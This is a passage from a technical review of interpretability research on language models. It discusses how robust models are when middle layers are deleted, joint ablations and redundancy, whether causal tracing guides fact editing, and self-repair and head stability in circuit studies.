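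Models trained to run one block of layers several times offer another test. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how widely attention spreads at each layer of four such models. In Ouro, which learned to loop from scratch, the pattern in every pass through the block resembled the pattern across all the layers of an ordinary Llama model, so such a sequence can develop more than once in the same forward pass. Huginn's pattern matched no ordinary model that they knew of. They attribute this to Huginn's extra normalisation, which prevents the very long vectors from forming.

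Architecture therefore affects which stages appear, and *universal* was probably too strong. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) likewise suggests that attention with learned gates may not need a distinct middle phase. The training data may matter too. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial language learned to represent the most deeply hidden structure in its middle layers and used the second half to refine its prediction. This resembles Lad's second and third stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) instead assigns reasoning to the middle layers and wording to the final ones.

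### What the deletion curve can show

The curve supports dividing a model into at most three regions: a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The border between building features and making predictions lies inside the robust middle, so the deletions provide no evidence for it. GPT-2 tolerates a swap of its last two layers, so these experiments provide little support for the fourth stage in that model.

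Small updates alone could produce much the same curve, since middle layers typically change the stream's direction much less than the first and last layers do. A model whose middle layers all did the same kind of work in small steps would also be robust in the middle. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In the eight trained models it covers, the stream enters a single "working phase" and stays there through the deep layers, which the paper describes as consistent with the finding that some layers can be removed or reordered. But it also cites evidence that probes grow more accurate in deeper layers, which doesn't fit the mid-depth peak for word senses.

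A model that works in stages need not be robust either. If every later layer needed a feature built by one layer, deleting that layer would severely damage the model's output, even if the stages were clearly separated. To explain why the middle layers are robust, Lad et al. have to assume that layers within a stage duplicate one another's work. They infer "ensembling" in the third stage partly from this robustness, but the second stage's layers are robust too, so robustness can't distinguish the two stages.

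Changing the order of layers is a better test. If a model must build features before it can turn them into predictions, moving layers across the border between those stages should do more harm than moving them within a stage. Lad and colleagues do not describe greater harm at the border when neighbouring layers are swapped, but a swap moves each layer by only one place, and the border is not sharp. Qi Sun and colleagues found that reversing the order of a whole block of middle layers did less harm than skipping the block. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence, although reversing the layers did lower scores. A fairer comparison would move equally large groups of layers over equal distances, once within a proposed stage and once across its border.

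## What does the robustness imply for where computation is located?

If deleting a middle layer barely changes a model's output, the layer may do nothing, it may do work that other layers duplicate, or it may do work that matters for only a few inputs. Each possibility has different implications for where in the model a computation happens.

### Idle layers, duplicated work and rarely needed work

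The table shows what each account predicts.

| Account of a middle layer | Removing it alone | Removing several such layers together | Tasks that are rare in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Other layers duplicate its work | Little loss | Much more than the sum of the separate losses | Little loss while a duplicate remains |
| Only some inputs need it | Little loss on average | About the sum of the separate losses | Large loss on the tasks that need it |

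Duplication shows up only when researchers remove layers together. Write $c(S)$ for the rise in loss after removing a set of layers $S$. The interaction between layers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mu(i,j) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

If either of two layers can supply a fact, removing one has no effect but removing both loses the fact, so the interaction is positive. If each layer is needed for a different 1% of tokens, the losses add up and the interaction is about zero.

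A positive interaction doesn't prove duplication, though. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and two layers contribute 2 each. Removing either layer leaves it ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 1. Accuracy falls only in the joint test, although neither layer replaces the other. The damage from two removals may also compound, as Kim and colleagues point out, because each removal alters what later layers receive.

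*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes heads whose contributions seem to add up in this way. In models that answer questions about pictures, these heads promote the answer expected from general knowledge when the picture contradicts it. Ablating 21 of them together in Qwen-VL 7B changed some answers, and for 85.5% of those, ablating any one head alone did not change the answer. Single ablations still reduced the expected answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In PaliGemma 3B, however, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

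### What joint removals have found

Some joint ablations do reveal duplication. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studies ten small transformers trained to sort. Ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. The paper cites this 14-fold ratio as evidence of redundancy, but the joint loss should be compared with the sum of the single losses, which would be several times 3.1. The evidence is stronger in one of the ten models, where the single ablations did no harm on average but the joint ablation reduced accuracy from 73% to zero.

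Neurons that duplicate each other's function can be in different layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six MLP neurons, spread over six layers, that the paper labels "an + vowel". The experimenters silenced nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or silencing the six. Silencing any one of the six left the predictions close to the intact model's, with a KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.07, but silencing several could change the predictions much more. Such duplication is not universal. In another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

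Su and colleagues have the most complete evidence on whole layers. They divided each model into groups of two layers and tested removing every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. The results are evidence against the idea that many layers are idle. Removing four idle groups from Llama 3.1 8B would leave perplexity unchanged, but removing even the least damaging combination of four raised it from 13.7 to 33.6. The results are still compatible with one or two idle layers.

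Duplication seems limited too. When Su and colleagues removed two groups from Llama, the combined loss differed from the sum of the separate losses by only 7% on average. With six groups the difference reached 25%, and in Qwen3-1.7B it reached 50%. Except for the few critical groups, interactions faded over three to six layers and were close to zero beyond about ten. Any layers that duplicate a layer's work are therefore mostly its near neighbours.

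Su and colleagues also replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map, fitted to the output of the last MLP before the gap. With six groups removed from Llama, the lowest perplexity of any combination was 84.2 without the maps and 35.1 with them. So a linear map could do much of the removed layers' work, even if no other layer was already doing it. In pruning studies that repair the model afterwards, a layer can therefore look unimportant either because its work is simple or because another layer duplicates it.

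How much a layer matters can also depend on the task. Layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, matters much more for maths than for trivia.

### Does locating a fact help to change it?

Causal tracing, which restores activations in a run with a corrupted subject, provided evidence that models retrieve facts in middle MLPs. Meng's group then built ROME, an editing method that changes one matrix in one MLP to replace a fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there.

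Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit succeeded completely. For the same facts and layers, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs.

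Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task nearly identical to the tracing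 experiment.

They explain this by suggesting that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the logit for "Spain", an edit at layer 6 that leads to an extra 8 for "Sweden" changes the answer, although the original fact is still in place.

They found this hypothesis surprising because they believed reordering layers does great damage. Later experiments found that swapping neighbouring middle layers usually does little harm, which makes the hypothesis less surprising. Their own evidence comes from short English prompts and two models of at most six billion parameters.

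Hase et al. still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where a change to the model would be most effective.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is?

Researchers often support a claim about where a computation is located by editing that part of the model and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where this evidence looked strong. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B because a simple classifier could tell true from false answers using their outputs. Adding a fixed vector to each selected head's output made the model more truthful. The same edit worked much less well on 16 random heads.

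The vectors came from average differences between true and false answers, so they were not necessarily the best edits for those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Editing a single head could also match the full training for five of 24 heads sampled at random, none of which had scored highly on the original classifier test.

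Location still mattered somewhat in this result, since the other 19 single heads were less effective and the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Truthfulness may also be more diffuse than a particular fact. But training can put new information into an edit, so a successful edit only shows that the model can be steered from that place, which may have had no special role before the edit.

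This also weakens Hase's result as possible evidence that causal tracing finds the wrong place. If edits succeed in many places, their success is a poor test of whether causal tracing found the right one.

### Three maps of the damage from typos

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, from August 2026, compares three ways to decide which layers are responsible when errors in a prompt make a model fail. The errors include typos, mistakes from text scanning and words replaced by others that sound the same. For each layer, the researchers measured:

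- **Sensitivity:** how far the errors turned the average residual stream vector, calculated as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the vector for the clean prompt.
- **Causality:** how many failed answers became right after they patched in the clean stream at that layer.
- **Capacity for repair:** how much accuracy improved after they trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, in a window of five layers around it.

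Of the five models in the main comparison, only Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B passed an initial check that patching all the layers together repaired at least 80% of the failures. In these two, the correlation between sensitivity and causality across layers ranged from −0.72 to −0.88. Patching worked best in early layers, roughly 1 to 8, where the residual stream had changed relatively little.

Neighbouring layers give similar results, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness. The 32 layers of each model therefore amount to only three to five independent observations. With five observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the paper's reported p-value below 0.001 looks too low.

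The patching method may also explain part of the pattern. While a model generates its answer, attention in every layer reads the values that layer stored for the prompt. If the researchers patched only the prompt, a patch at layer 1 would correct the stored values in all later layers, but a patch at layer 20 would leave the corrupted values in earlier layers unchanged. Early patches would then work better even if the early layers had no special role.

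The table shows how much adapters changed accuracy on GSM8K problems with errors in them, in percentage points.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| About 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Early middle | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| Middle | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Late middle | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Deepest | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
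| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

According to the abstract, adapters did the most harm at the layers that the diagnostics flagged. The table only partly supports this for patching. In Llama, the window where adapters did the most harm overlaps the layers where patching worked best. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the layers where patching worked best caused a drop of only about one point, and the most harmful window was deeper. Qwen 2.5 7B had failed the check on patching, so its results can't show whether the claim holds. In all three models, adapters in early and middle layers did harm, while those in the deepest layers did almost nothing.

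The paper's explanation is that a patch supplies the right vector for one input, while an adapter has to learn one change for all inputs. That change also alters what every later layer receives, even when the prompt has no errors. This plausibly explains why restoring a layer and retraining it have different effects. But the researchers found that the earliest adapters disrupted clean inputs most, so layers 0 to 4 should have been the worst place for adapters. They were not the worst in any of the three models. On MMLU, where answers are short, the harm was much smaller.

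### Functions may be local within layers

Each layer in Llama 3.1 70B has 64 attention heads and 28,672 MLP neurons, which may serve many different purposes. A function could therefore depend on a small set of components without any layer being dedicated to it.

The name mover heads in GPT-2 Small are one example, and Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a larger group using only the model's weights. For each pair of components, the method compares the directions that one writes to the stream with those that the other reads:

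$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix the earlier component writes with, $R is the matrix the later component reads with, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the size of a matrix. $C$ is high if the later component responds especially strongly to what the earlier one writes. Grouping heads by these scores put all five known induction heads in the same group as two of the three name movers. Ablating the group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. Strong connections often spanned many layers, so a search that treats each layer as a unit would split such a group.

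Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for specialised MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains. Each task consisted of paired problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

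where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit difference between the two answers. This estimates the effect of patching the neuron without having to patch millions of neurons one by one.

One experiment took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on every other task.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
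|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The higher figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Some of those tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. But the difference appeared in every domain and every model, and the results were similar with zero and mean ablation.

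The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, although language also had some in early layers. This helps explain how a model can have specialised parts and still work when a layer is deleted. In an 80-layer model, one layer contains 1.25% of the neurons, over twelve times as many as Han and colleagues ablated for a task. But if a task's neurons are spread over many layers, deleting one layer removes only a few of them.

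Other studies find less specialisation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected the most important 10% of components for each of six tasks. With one selection method, ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 to 1.6 points more than on other tasks. With another, the gap was 5.4 to 6.9 points. The difference from Han's results may come from the size of the selection, because the top 10% probably includes many components that every task needs.

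How localized a computation is also depends on the kind of task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies groups of features that a model uses together. Ablating the group for facts about one country left accuracy at or near 100% in most other tests, even for facts about other countries. Ablating the group for changing the form of a verb lowered accuracy on all the tasks, to as low as 62–73%.

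### A retrained model may use different heads

A head that performs a function in one model might not do so if the model were trained again. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small model designs repeatedly from different random starting points, making 50 copies of most designs and five of each design the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy.

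Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. When heads could be matched with heads from any layer, middle heads often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer, so similar behaviour can appear at a slightly different depth.

The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did. But Bali and colleagues compared streams by how similarly they arranged the same prompts, and heads by where they attended, so the size of the gap means little. Heads with different attention patterns can also write similar information. Still, the results fit the idea that training can produce much the same stream while dividing the work differently among the heads. A common form of weight decay made heads considerably more consistent and barely changed perplexity, so the variation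 may be smaller in models trained that way.

The middle heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer, which makes it less likely that a layer contains many nearly identical heads. Yet in later layers, the heads that varied most between copies of the model tended to be relatively important to its performance, although these correlations were weak.

These results don't contradict Han's, because each trained copy of a model could have specialised components in different places. But they limit what we can learn from a circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. A circuit found in one copy may describe that copy accurately but not include the heads that another copy would use.

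### How can circuit studies avoid underrating components?

Circuit searches often start by scoring components one at a time. Self-repair makes these scores unreliable for both the backup components and the components whose loss they offset.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss backups completely. A simple example shows why. Let $s$ be 1 when the main component works and 0 when it is missing, and let a backup contribute

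$$\max(0,\; 1 - 2s)$$

In the intact model, the backup contributes 0, a small change in $s$ makes no difference, and ablating the backup has no effect. The same is true of a useless component that always contributes 0. The backup contributes 1 only after the main component is removed.

Joint ablation can reveal such backups. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three main name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Gong's group also tested whether their method responds to damage in general. They repeated the test with other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The method no longer found the backups and ranked them slightly below other heads on average. This control is stricter than a comparison with random heads, because removing most heads does little damage.

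But removing more components doesn't always do more harm. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, resample-ablated the 26 heads of the same circuit, and the right name's lead fell by about 4.7 logits. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.7. With the circuit ablated, the other heads must on balance have been reducing the right name's lead.

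Patching in both directions provides another check. Write $Y$ for the output score, with the first subscript for the component and the second for the rest of the model, each either clean ($c$) or corrupted ($n$). The effect of corrupting the component in a clean run exceeds the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run by

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{cc} - Y_{cn} - Y_{nc} + Y_{nn}$$

Suppose $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If either the component or the rest of the model is enough for a right answer, INT is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If both are needed, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. A value near zero means that the component's effect barely depends on the rest of the model, at least for that pair of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for the backup name movers, as the first case would suggest.

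Comparing direct and total effects can also reveal self-repair. But measuring only direct effects misses components that mainly provide input to later layers, and overstates the importance of components whose output later layers routinely cancel.

The replacement value also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, which correspond to +1 and −1 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for $\lambda$. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to −2, so the ablation pushes it past its value for the false statement instead of just removing the signal. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 3, mean ablation corresponds to −0.5. Two studies can therefore ablate the same neuron and disturb the model quite differently.

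A component's importance can depend on the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan's group ranked the attention heads twice, by the effect of corrupting them in a clean run and by the effect of restoring them in a corrupted run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompts had the two names swapped, but 0.51 when unrelated names replaced them, and as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.
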